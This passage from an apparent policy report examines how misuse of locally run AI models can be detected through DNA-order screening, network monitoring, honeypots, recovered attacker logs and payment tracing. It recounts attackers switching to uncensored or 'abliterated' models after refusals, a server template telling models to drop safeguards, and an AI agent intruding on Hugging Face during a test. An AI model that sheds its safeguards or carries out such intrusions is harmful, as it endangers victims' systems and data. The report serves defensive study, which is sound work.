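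The US, China and the EU together have about 70 percent of gene-length suppliers. Even if all of them complied, that would fall short of IFP's 80 percent, so other countries or voluntary screening would have to make up the difference.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Using one instead of ordering from a DNA supplier is roughly like running a local copy of a model instead of a hosted one, because after the sale no outside company necessarily learns what the owner makes. IFP says few are in use today but expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences.

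A supplier can at least check the buyer at the time of sale, as the 2024 framework required. NSTM-6 goes further by requiring machines bought under the policy to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Owners may use these machines offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography makes it possible to screen sequences for machines that never connect to the internet. For example, a screening service could approve a sequence and attach a digital signature. The laboratory would carry the approved file to the machine by hand, and the machine could check the signature before starting work. This protects secrecy better than a permanent connection, but it depends on the owner not being able to alter the machine easily, so IFP also recommends security certification.

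Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the policy applies only to new machines, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older ones. Older machines still need chemical reagents. IFP proposes standard checks on reagent purchases, which could keep the owners of these machines in contact with sellers who know who they are.

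Manufacturers can still build screening into most of the synthesizers that will ever exist. IFP reasonably says that doing so now would be far easier than modifying thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues say they know of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

### Orders spread across suppliers

Each supplier normally knows only about its own orders, so if a buyer splits a purchase among several companies, each may receive an order that looks unimportant. An AI company can similarly miss misuse spread over many accounts. The IGSC members that contacted Esvelt's group said they had no way to detect split orders.

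Suppliers could detect split orders by pooling their data, but an order can reveal what a drug company is working on, and suppliers don't want competitors to know their customers. Edison and colleagues suggest sharing only partial matches to regulated sequences. Most orders would never enter the shared system, which could raise an alarm when several partial matches added up to something dangerous. The system would need to do this without showing the sequences to other suppliers, which is why the Senate bill specifies split-order detection that preserves privacy.

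IFP reports early work on a clearinghouse for the industry but considers the problem unsolved, with coordination as much of an obstacle as the technology. A clearinghouse also can't match an order that a supplier never submits. Short pieces of DNA add to the difficulty because they contain less information about their origin and up to five times as many companies make them.

A shared system for customer checks might be easier to build. A researcher would prove once that she works at a genuine laboratory, then show the same credential to every supplier. This would save her and the suppliers money and make it easier to notice when one customer buys related DNA from several suppliers. But every supplier would also accept a stolen or wrongly issued credential, so the issuer would have to be able to cancel it quickly.

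### Other purchases and threats without ordered DNA

Some toxins are small molecules that an organism makes through a series of chemical reactions. For *Building Barricades* (2026), Roehner, Bartley and colleagues built an AI agent, mainly from open-source tools, to see how far it could help a non-expert plan such a process. From a one-line request, it produced plausible designs for several known toxins. The researchers did not make any of them, and they consider the complexity of the biology the strongest remaining obstacle.

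The researchers responded with two kinds of purchase check. The first expands DNA screening to cover the enzymes (proteins that drive chemical reactions) that toxin production most depends on. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has begun to do this. The second extends existing controls on chemicals to the raw materials. Since many of these have ordinary uses, the researchers suggest looking for distinctive combinations of chemicals, equipment and protective clothing, or for a sudden change in a customer's orders. Banks use similar methods to detect fraud.

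Watching for combinations might reveal a project that no single purchase would, and a sudden change in orders could expose a trusted customer who had turned to something else. But the evidence is much weaker than for DNA. Roehner and colleagues propose the method without testing it, and laboratories often change direction for innocent reasons. Because dangerous buyers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more cases than staff can investigate. The checks would also require sellers to share or retain a lot of information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

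Screening DNA orders helps least against an attacker who doesn't place one. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter an organism without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Someone who obtains a live pathogen can skip much of the work, and IFP considers live pathogens about as important a chokepoint as synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to secure both live pathogens and the laboratories that do experiments for paying clients. Like cloud companies, these laboratories own the equipment, follow the client's instructions and can ask what the work is for.

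An employee of a laboratory that already holds a dangerous pathogen may not need to buy anything. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass checks that would stop a stranger. Detecting such a person depends on the laboratory's stock records, its entry controls, and colleagues willing to report problems.

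## Detecting attacks in network traffic and on seized machines

Victims of hacking can collect evidence without help from the model's developer. Someone who wants to steal a hospital's records has to reach the hospital's computers, and the hospital can watch its own network. This evidence is useful because screening purchases is unlikely to catch a hacker with a local copy of a model, who doesn't need to order DNA and can rent one server for a day without attracting attention.

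### Which stages of an attack a defender can see

Some stages of a cyberattack take place on other people's systems. The attacker scans networks to learn what software they run, gets in through a flaw or with a stolen password, moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, and copies data out. The rest of the work can happen on the attacker's own machine. In Lee's tests, for instance, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. Firefox users would have had nothing to detect until someone tried those attacks on them.

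| Stage | Where it usually happens | What the victim can record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and choosing targets | Attacker's machine and public websites | Almost nothing |
| Finding a flaw | Attacker's own copy of the software | Nothing |
| Writing attack code | Attacker's machine | Nothing |
| Scanning | Edge of the victim's network | Connection attempts |
| Entry | Victim's machines | Log-ins, odd requests, new programs |
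| Movement | Victim's internal network | Use of stolen passwords, connections between machines |
| Theft of data | Victim's network and attacker's server | Unusual outgoing transfers |

If an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer may have a record of the planning, the search for flaws and the coding. Nobody has that record when the attacker runs a local copy, so defenders lose the earliest warnings.

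Once an attack reaches the victim's network, the attacker's choice of model makes little difference to what the victim can record. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The agent abused a program that processes datasets, stole passwords and keys, and moved on to other groups of servers. Elastic, a security company, found that the detection rules it already sold covered each stage of the attack. OpenAI's models carried out the attack during a test of their abilities, but the same rules would apply if GLM-5.3 took the same steps. Elastic sells the rules and made the comparison after the attack, so the comparison shows that the rules are relevant but not that they would have stopped the agent in time. Open-weight models can also help defenders, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, according to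 its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

Network monitoring can't detect misuse that doesn't involve a victim's network. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, knew of this only because the person talked about it.

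### Download records at model-sharing sites

The earliest possible sign is the download of the model, which comes before any harm. A platform such as Hugging Face can count downloads and log each downloader's internet address, as well as the account if the person has signed in. Some developers require users to sign in and share contact details before downloading. If police already have a suspect, they could ask the platform what that person downloaded and when.

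Download records are a poor way to find suspects. Nearly all downloads are innocent, and someone who downloads a model to a rented server leaves the cloud company's IP address instead of their own. A very large download might draw attention in a few places. For example, an employer might notice someone downloading GLM-5.3 on an office network, since its 756 GB would take about an hour and 40 minutes at a gigabit per second. A small model is only about the size of a film, so its download would probably not stand out.

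ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Three, with 482 downloads between them, had names that advertised hacking ability. As with ThreatDown's totals, the download counts don't show what the downloaders wanted, and outsiders can't learn who they were by scanning public models.

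### Behaviour and timing

During an attack, defenders can look for signs that an AI agent is carrying it out, such as quick reactions and many actions at once. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attacker known as JADEPUFFER whose agent failed to insert a stolen credential, worked out that a piece of software was missing, and sent a corrected set of commands within 31 seconds.

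Tenable also describes an attack on the Taiwanese government in the first four days of July 2026. Up to eight agents working at once started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems and broke into 85 accounts. Taiwan's digital ministry said its own monitoring units first noticed the unusual activity that month, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). This is good evidence that ordinary monitoring can detect an agent, but weaker evidence that it can do so in time, since the attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records.

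Tenable recommends watching for rapid sequences of requests, mass password testing, and scans of several connected systems within minutes of a break-in. These are signs of automation, but hackers used fast automated tools long before language models. Adaptation is probably a better sign of an AI agent. An agent can read an error message and try something that addresses it, while a simple script repeats the failed step or stops. A skilled person can also adapt, but usually needs more than 31 seconds.

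Legitimate security testing is the most awkward source of false alarms, because Tenable says agents' traffic closely resembles it. Companies pay testers to attack their networks, and those testers may use the same agents as criminals. The defender has to find out whether anyone authorised the test, and can't tell from the traffic alone.

Timing is also a poor guide to whether the model runs locally. In GPUStack's test, a server handling 256 requests at once produced about eight tokens a second for each. At that speed, an agent that wrote 240 tokens before every command would pause for 30 seconds each time. If a less busy server were ten times as fast, the pause would be three seconds. The pause depends on the hardware, the number of other users and how much the model writes before acting, so a slow hosted model and a busy local one could produce the same pauses.

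The sophistication of an operation used to be another clue to who was behind it, because a complex operation suggested an experienced group. Anthropic (2026) says this clue is no longer reliable now that AI helps with every part of an operation.

### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is suspicious. This avoids most of the false alarms that come from watching a busy network. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, recommends building honeypots that trap hackers' agents. He also wants companies to log what AI agents do on their networks.

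In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, added two tests for AI agents to a standard decoy server. The first was text that would lead a language model to respond in a way that an ordinary attack program would not. The second measured response time, because a human who understood the text would usually take longer than an agent. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents.

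That is about one possible agent per million attempts. This rate isn't the share of attackers who use AI, since one attacker can make thousands of attempts. The trial also predates the much more capable agents of 2026. It is mainly useful for showing that a decoy can pick out a few likely agents from an enormous amount of ordinary automated traffic.

A decoy on the public internet can give warning before an attacker reaches a real system. One inside a company's network can give warning during an attack, perhaps before anything is stolen. Either can record the AI agent's commands and the tools it brings. But a decoy that detects no agents is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI. An attacker may never find the decoy, and an agent that does may ignore the hidden instructions meant to expose it, which models are getting better at doing. An attacker may also use AI only to plan the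 attack, then use ordinary tools on the network.

### Malware that calls or carries a model

LAMEHUG got its commands from an open-weight model, whereas malicious software usually contains its commands or gets them from a server that the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found LAMEHUG in emails to government officials. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and ran the commands the model returned. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, LAMEHUG collected system information and documents and sent them to the attackers. MITRE attributes its use to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

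The emails exposed LAMEHUG, but its use of a model also left a trace in network traffic. It reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, and Splunk's *Analytics Story* notes that such traffic is abnormal in most company networks. Defenders could look for it, though it would be weak evidence of an attack in a firm whose engineers use Hugging Face every day. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that IBM analysts warned that malware which gets new commands from a model may be harder for security software to recognise. Software that looks for known malicious code has less to match when the commands change.

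LAMEHUG used a hosted copy of an open-weight model, so an outside company received every prompt and could have logged it or closed the account. It is sometimes mistaken for a case of open-weight misuse beyond anyone's view. CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos found, also sends its prompts to outside companies. Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant* explains that the program requests instructions from four AI services instead of contacting the attacker's server. Investigators therefore don't have that server as a lead, but the four companies that run the services may have account records.

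In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock sent prompts to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, and the model wrote scripts to search for files, copy them and encrypt them. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, where the researchers had uploaded it during testing. Defenders therefore learned of the method without any known victim, but a criminal would have had no reason to reveal it so early.

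With a design like PromptLock's, no AI company receives the prompts. If the model runs on the attacker's server, the infected machine still has to contact that server, and defenders may notice this just as they notice other malware contacting its controller. If the malware carries the model, this traffic can disappear, but gpt-oss-20b takes up about 13 GB and would put a heavy load on an ordinary computer. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

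Both programs also contained their prompts. An analyst who obtains such a file can read in fairly plain language what the author wanted, and can search malware collections for similar prompts. This evidence is unusually helpful, but someone has to find the file, and an attacker who uses AI only to write ordinary malware leaves no prompt in it.

### Model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and many people have done so without requiring a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The security company SentinelOne conducted the survey with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. A little over 30 percent of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

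Most of the servers were visible only briefly. The researchers saw 36 percent of them only once, while the 13 percent seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. A core of about 23,000 servers produced most of the activity, so anyone trying to reduce the risk could start with those.

An open server lists its models and sometimes their standing instructions. At least 201 servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, used a standard template that told the model to drop its safeguards. The true number could be higher because the researchers could read only some of the instructions, and the count doesn't show how many of the operators were criminals. Nearly half of all the servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other programs.

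A survey like this can reveal which models people run before anyone has used them to cause harm. But it finds only people who left a server open, which a careful attacker wouldn't do. This survey also reveals little about the most capable open-weight models, because it ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The most common size range was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and models of that size are far too small to carry out the long attacks that AISI simulated.

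The owners of these servers are more likely to be victims than culprits. Censys' *Ollama Drama* mentioned only anecdotal cases of misuse. By October 2026 there was a clearer case. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

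When attackers borrow a model in this way, their prompts pass through someone else's machine. The owner could keep logs or notice that the chips are busy at odd hours, but many owners won't, particularly at home. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on the method, and points out that security teams often have no authority over machines in homes or on cheap rented servers. Investigators who trace an attack to one of these machines may find an owner who did not know anyone else was using it.

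### Logs and files on attackers' machines

The fullest evidence of AI misuse comes from the machines the attacker used, where programs that run AI agents often save each session's prompts, commands and results. These programs can save sessions whether the model is hosted or local, so the logs may survive even when no AI company has a record.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* shows how much investigators can learn from an attacker's working files. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the OALABS researchers and was using it to attack others. The friend saved the files before cleaning the machine. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent, and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The logs also revealed who the attacker was and that he was in Addis Ababa, according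 to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

Although the models were hosted, they did little to hold the attacker back. Across all those sessions, Claude issued nine policy warnings and Codex one. OALABS thinks he could probably have done the same with less restrictive models such as Kimi, a Chinese open-weight family. If he had run one privately, the session files on the friend's server could have been just as informative.

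The files also mixed the activity of two people. The attacker had copied his Claude installation from a web developer whose server was hacked in February 2026, and it still held months of the developer's innocent sessions. OALABS had to put everything in date order to separate the two users. A less careful investigator might have treated the developer as a suspect. The logs were also an incomplete record of what the attacker achieved. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* notes that they did not confirm whether he made any money from the stolen data.

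In August 2026, Cisco Talos studied a larger collection of such files, which hackers had exposed online by mistake. One Spanish-speaking hacker asked an agent to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging app Telegram. When the model objected, he switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Talos does not say whether the uncensored model ran on the hacker's own hardware, so this is evidence that he moved away from safeguards, but not necessarily to a local copy.

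Talos' other cases show how incomplete recovered files can be. The researchers had the instructions a French-speaking hacker wrote for his AI and the resulting tools, but none of his conversations with it. Another operator had AI throughout his servers and was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but nothing in the recovered conversations connected the AI to the mining tools. Talos also could not always tell criminals from people doing authorised security tests, because both said they had permission.

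BOSSAI is the clearest 2026 case of attacks with local models. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten of these organisations. Acronis researchers came across the operator's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his command history and victims' data.

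The operator first tried commercial models, which helped him build his system but mostly refused to attack anyone. Chinese open-weight models refused too. He then ran "abliterated" models himself, which are models altered so that they no longer refuse. Acronis found that these were less effective and short of computing power. The agents made many mistakes and passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. A scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre.

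BOSSAI confirms that criminals can do real damage with local copies, but that keeping their use private can still mean giving up a good deal of capability. It is weaker evidence of what a well-equipped group could do with GLM-5.3, because the operator's lack of computing power suggests they ran a much smaller model.

Agents can also expose the people who use them. According to CybersecAsia, a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe had turned off logging and hidden behind other servers. His agent then started a web server in his working folder, which put his access keys, target lists and session logs on the public internet. CloudSEK, another security company, found an operator's entire home folder on an open server. In both cases, anyone scanning the internet at the right time could have found the evidence.

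Investigators occasionally find evidence of misuse while an attack is still under way. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* describes how the security company Hunt.io found three open folders on a server in Hong Kong in July 2026, while an agent was still exploring the ministry's network. The operator had already broken into several of the ministry's systems. Such a discovery could help limit the damage, but defenders can't rely on making one.

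Such finds may become more common, since Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that attackers are increasingly using multi-agent systems, which leave more files behind. But the finds will still overrepresent careless people. Every operator described here made a mistake or left files on a machine that someone else could examine, and nobody knows how many other operators did neither.

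Police who seize a computer have a better chance of detecting misuse by a careful user. They can look for saved conversations and compare any model files with published ones. An exact copy is easy to recognise from its digital signature, while an altered one may need a fingerprinting method such as AttnDiff. Encryption can keep investigators out, and a rented server may no longer hold the customer's files by the time investigators request them. Finding a model is also much weaker evidence than finding a conversation. Millions of people have downloaded open-weight models, and a model stored beside malicious code may not have been used to write it.

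### Whether investigators can identify the model

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What gave it away | Model | How investigators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Emails to officials | Qwen2.5-Coder, hosted | The program's code |
| PromptLock | An upload to VirusTotal | gpt-oss-20b, self-hosted | The program's code |
| OALABS case | A hacked server | Claude and Codex, hosted | Session logs |
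| Talos' Telegram case | Files exposed by mistake | An uncensored model, location unclear | Prompt logs |
| BOSSAI | The attacker's open server | Abliterated models, local | The agents' conversations |
| knaithe | Files that his agent exposed | Mainly DeepSeek, location unclear | Settings and session logs |
| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unusual network activity | Unclear | – |

Whenever investigators identified a model, they had the attacker's code or files. None of these identifications came from network traffic alone.

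Reports of the attack on Taiwan's government leave it unclear where the hackers' AI model ran. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used open-source AI models. Tenable says they combined two open-source agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model tools and organise its work. Such a framework can call a hosted model as easily as a local one, so the framework's use doesn't show where the model ran. Similarly, knaithe's use of DeepSeek doesn't show where that model ran.

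Identifying a model from its behaviour may be possible in principle. *LLMmap* (2024), by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, could distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95 percent accuracy after as few as eight questions. A decoy might use a similar method if it could draw an agent into answering questions. But the researchers could question an application directly, while a victim normally receives only commands. An attacker may also have altered the model. For now, an investigator who has only network records should list the model as unknown.

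Defenders often don't need to know which AI model an attacker used. A hospital under attack has to block the intruder, change stolen passwords and repair the flaw whichever model is involved, and waiting to identify the model would give the attacker more time.

Identifying the model an attacker used is most helpful for catching them if the model was hosted, because the host may have the attacker's name, payment details and records of other victims. Identifying a local model helps much less with this. But it still matters to governments deciding how to treat open-weight releases, and to defenders who need to know what attackers can do without a hosted service. Incident reports would be more useful to both groups if they stated which model the attacker used, where it ran and the evidence for each, and noted when either is unknown.

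## Following payments

Someone who runs a local copy of a model doesn't pay an AI company, but may still pay for chips, server time or laboratory supplies. Most of these payments go through banks, and banks in most countries must by law look for signs of crime.

A bank is more likely to detect the money that misuse brings in than the money spent preparing for it. Preparation spending is usually small and looks like ordinary business. Proceeds from fraud, ransom or theft tend to be larger, they come from a victim who may complain, and the criminal has to move them before spending them.

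### Preparation costs and reporting thresholds

US banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A currency transaction report is automatic and covers cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 in a day. A suspicious activity report covers a transaction that the bank suspects involves crime, typically one of $5,000 or more. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) points out that the $10,000 threshold has not changed in over fifty years and that the $5,000 threshold dates from the 1990s.

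The table compares the $5,000 threshold with the rental prices given earlier for Nvidia's H200 chips and with other likely purchases.

| Purchase | Cost | Share of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One gene-length DNA order | $70–210 | 1–4% |
| A day of compressed GLM-5.3 on 4 rented chips | $520–660 | 10–13% |
| A day of GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter on 8 rented chips | $1,040–1,320 | 21–26% |
| A week of the same | $7,260–9,250 | 145–185% |
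| A month of a thousand long-running agents | About $2.5 million | 50,000% |

An eight-chip server would have to run for about four or five days before the bill reached $5,000, far longer than a single attack run takes.

Even this comparison makes the banks' position look better than it is, because a payment above the threshold doesn't trigger a report by itself. The automatic report applies only to cash, and people normally rent servers by card or bank transfer. The other report requires suspicion, and a $9,000 payment to a well-known cloud company gives a bank no reason for suspicion. Every American business has to report cash payments of more than $10,000, so buying a second-hand server that way would create a record, but paying by transfer would not create such a report. Businesses filed 420,400 of these cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal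 Year 2025* (2026).

The businesses that know most about a purchase have no duty to file suspicious activity reports. In its April 2026 proposal to reform the rules, FinCEN lists the industries that must run anti-money-laundering programmes. They include banks, casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals, but not chip sellers, cloud companies or laboratory suppliers. Banks have to report, but they usually know only the payee, the date and the amount.

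American policy is moving towards fewer reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department might raise both thresholds and consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would hinder the detection of preparation spending only a little, because most of it already falls below the current ones. They could hinder the detection of proceeds more. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows that in roughly 70 percent of its investigations that began solely with a cash report, the main subject had at least one report for under $20,000.

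Banks must keep identifying information about transfers of $3,000 or more. A separate proposal by regulators would have lowered this threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers. The lower threshold might have covered a foreign customer who paid by transfer for one day on an eight-chip server. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the regulators dropped the plan on 9 November 2026.

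### Why proceeds are easier to see

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses totalling $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints. A loss of that size is eight times the $5,000 threshold and would pay for a private eight-chip server for at least a month.

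The victim's bank has a record of where the money went, and the victim has a reason to ask for it back. The criminal must move the money out of the first account before anyone freezes it, and eventually turn it into something spendable. Each transfer creates another record, often at a company that checks its customers' identities.

Criminals therefore pay specialists to move money for them. The tracing company Chainalysis estimates that launderers handled more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that $16.1 billion of this went through Chinese-language networks, which used nearly 1,800 active wallets, each holding the keys that control someone's cryptocurrency. Investigators can thus see a great deal of criminal money without being able to stop it.

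An attack for profit may also leave no payment trail to the attacker. In the JADEPUFFER case, where an AI agent carried out most of a ransomware attack, an analyst told Axios that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address in its ransom demand. A victim who paid could have sent the money to an address nobody controlled, and investigators watching that address would have learned nothing about the attacker.

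### From a customer check to a frozen account

A bank's first chance to detect a criminal is the know-your-customer check it runs when someone opens an account. AI has made this check less reliable. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes sellers who offer fake selfies, altered documents and synthetic video meant to pass remote identity checks. Criminals can use the resulting accounts to receive stolen money under names that can't be traced to them.

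Official guidance on AI and fraud deals largely with this problem. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). It told banks to look for identity photos that conflict with a customer's other details, and to put a standard phrase in their reports so that analysts could find them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* in December 2025. According to Business Standard, the paper also warns that criminals could use predictive models to evade banks' monitoring and AI agents to run large numbers of accounts for moving money. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was making criminal operations easier to automate and harder to detect.

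This guidance helps a bank equally well whether the fake came from a hosted model or a local copy, so a bank that catches the fake learns nothing about where the model ran.

Once an account is open, software checks its transactions against fixed rules and the customer's usual behaviour. For example, it might flag a student's account that receives $40,000 from a stranger and sends it abroad within an hour. An employee then reviews the alert and either closes it or writes a suspicious activity report, which American banks must not disclose to the customer. The banks generally have 30 days to file after detecting the activity, so reports are better for building a case than for stopping a payment.

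Banks can also share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to do so, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN. Sharing helps when each bank sees only part of a pattern, as DNA suppliers do when a customer splits an order among them.

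Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists the sending and receiving addresses but not their owners' names. Analysts look for addresses that seem to have the same owner, for instance because one transaction spends money from several of them. They label the addresses they can identify from victims' complaints, seized devices or test purchases. When the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, police can ask the exchange for the account holder's name.

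In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), the head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis told a US Senate committee that one identified payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments. Chainalysis once followed a ransom paid for a trafficking victim in the KK Park compound in Myanmar to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars from scams. The company sells tracing tools, so she has an interest in presenting successes. The method is sound, but it relies on inferring who owns an address, and it stalls when money reaches a service that keeps no customer records or won't share them.

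The last step is to freeze the money, which stops it from moving while the authorities establish whose it is. A court can then order its seizure. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team started this process for 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent. That rate covers only cases that reached the team, and the amount frozen was about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's centre that year.

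One of the FBI's cases shows the value and limits of the procedure. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received over $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The following month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. But the account's owner was a victim of another scam who had been following the criminals' instructions, so tracing the payments to the owner did not lead to the criminals.

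### How often investigators use the reports

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year. Investigators use only a small share. In a letter arguing for higher reporting thresholds, the Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee cite a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that law enforcement had accessed 5.4 percent of cash reports. They also say that about 4 percent of suspicious activity reports lead to follow-up inquiries, a figure from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and would like its members to file fewer reports.

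FinCEN's figures look much more favourable because they are shares of investigations, not of reports. In the same fiscal year, 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime had links to suspicious activity or cash reports, as did 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. Both sets of figures can be correct, since millions of reports may go unread while the few that investigators read matter a great deal.

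How often a report starts an investigation is the more useful measure for detecting misuse. At the IRS, 88.6 percent of criminal investigations opened in the 2025 fiscal year involved a main subject with at least one bank filing, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing. Even for an agency that specialises in money, bank reports seem to help more with investigating known suspects than with finding unknown ones.

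Investigators who reasonably suspect a named person of money laundering or terrorism can also ask banks to search for that person's accounts. FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. This could help if, for example, a recovered session log identified someone who had used a local copy of a model for fraud.

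In its April proposal, FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect and report all potentially illicit transactions, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

### Estimates of AI-linked scam revenue

The FBI's figure of $893 million is the most direct estimate of losses to AI-assisted fraud, since it comes from individual complaints. It makes up about 4 percent of losses reported to the bureau's centre. But the figure depends on victims knowing that a criminal used AI, which is hard to tell from a well-written message. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks the figure may be too low.

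The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for unreported crimes and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. Its estimate for all online crime is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, and multiplying $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the group seems to have assumed that victims report AI fraud as often as other online crime. They may report it more or less often, and the adjustment doesn't account for victims who reported a fraud without realising that it involved AI.

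Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency scams, with or without AI, took at least $14 billion worldwide in 2025, and it expects the total to pass $17 billion as it identifies more addresses. To study AI's effect, the company looked for scams whose wallets had paid Chinese-language sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Burns Koven testified that these scams took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518.

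The difference is large, but AI may explain only some of it. A scam that already earns millions can afford more tools and has more uses for them, so success may lead scams to buy AI, as well as AI making them more successful. Scams that buy several criminal services are probably better organised in other ways too. But Burns Koven says that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase. Those scams are in the comparison group, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

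None of these estimates separates fraud that used hosted models from fraud that used local copies. A payment to a scammer looks the same whichever model wrote the messages, so better fraud statistics would not show how much misuse has moved out of AI companies' view.

### Payments for access to unrestricted models

Some criminals buy access to a model from other criminals instead of running one themselves. This changes what investigators can see, because the money a buyer spends preparing for a crime becomes the seller's proceeds.

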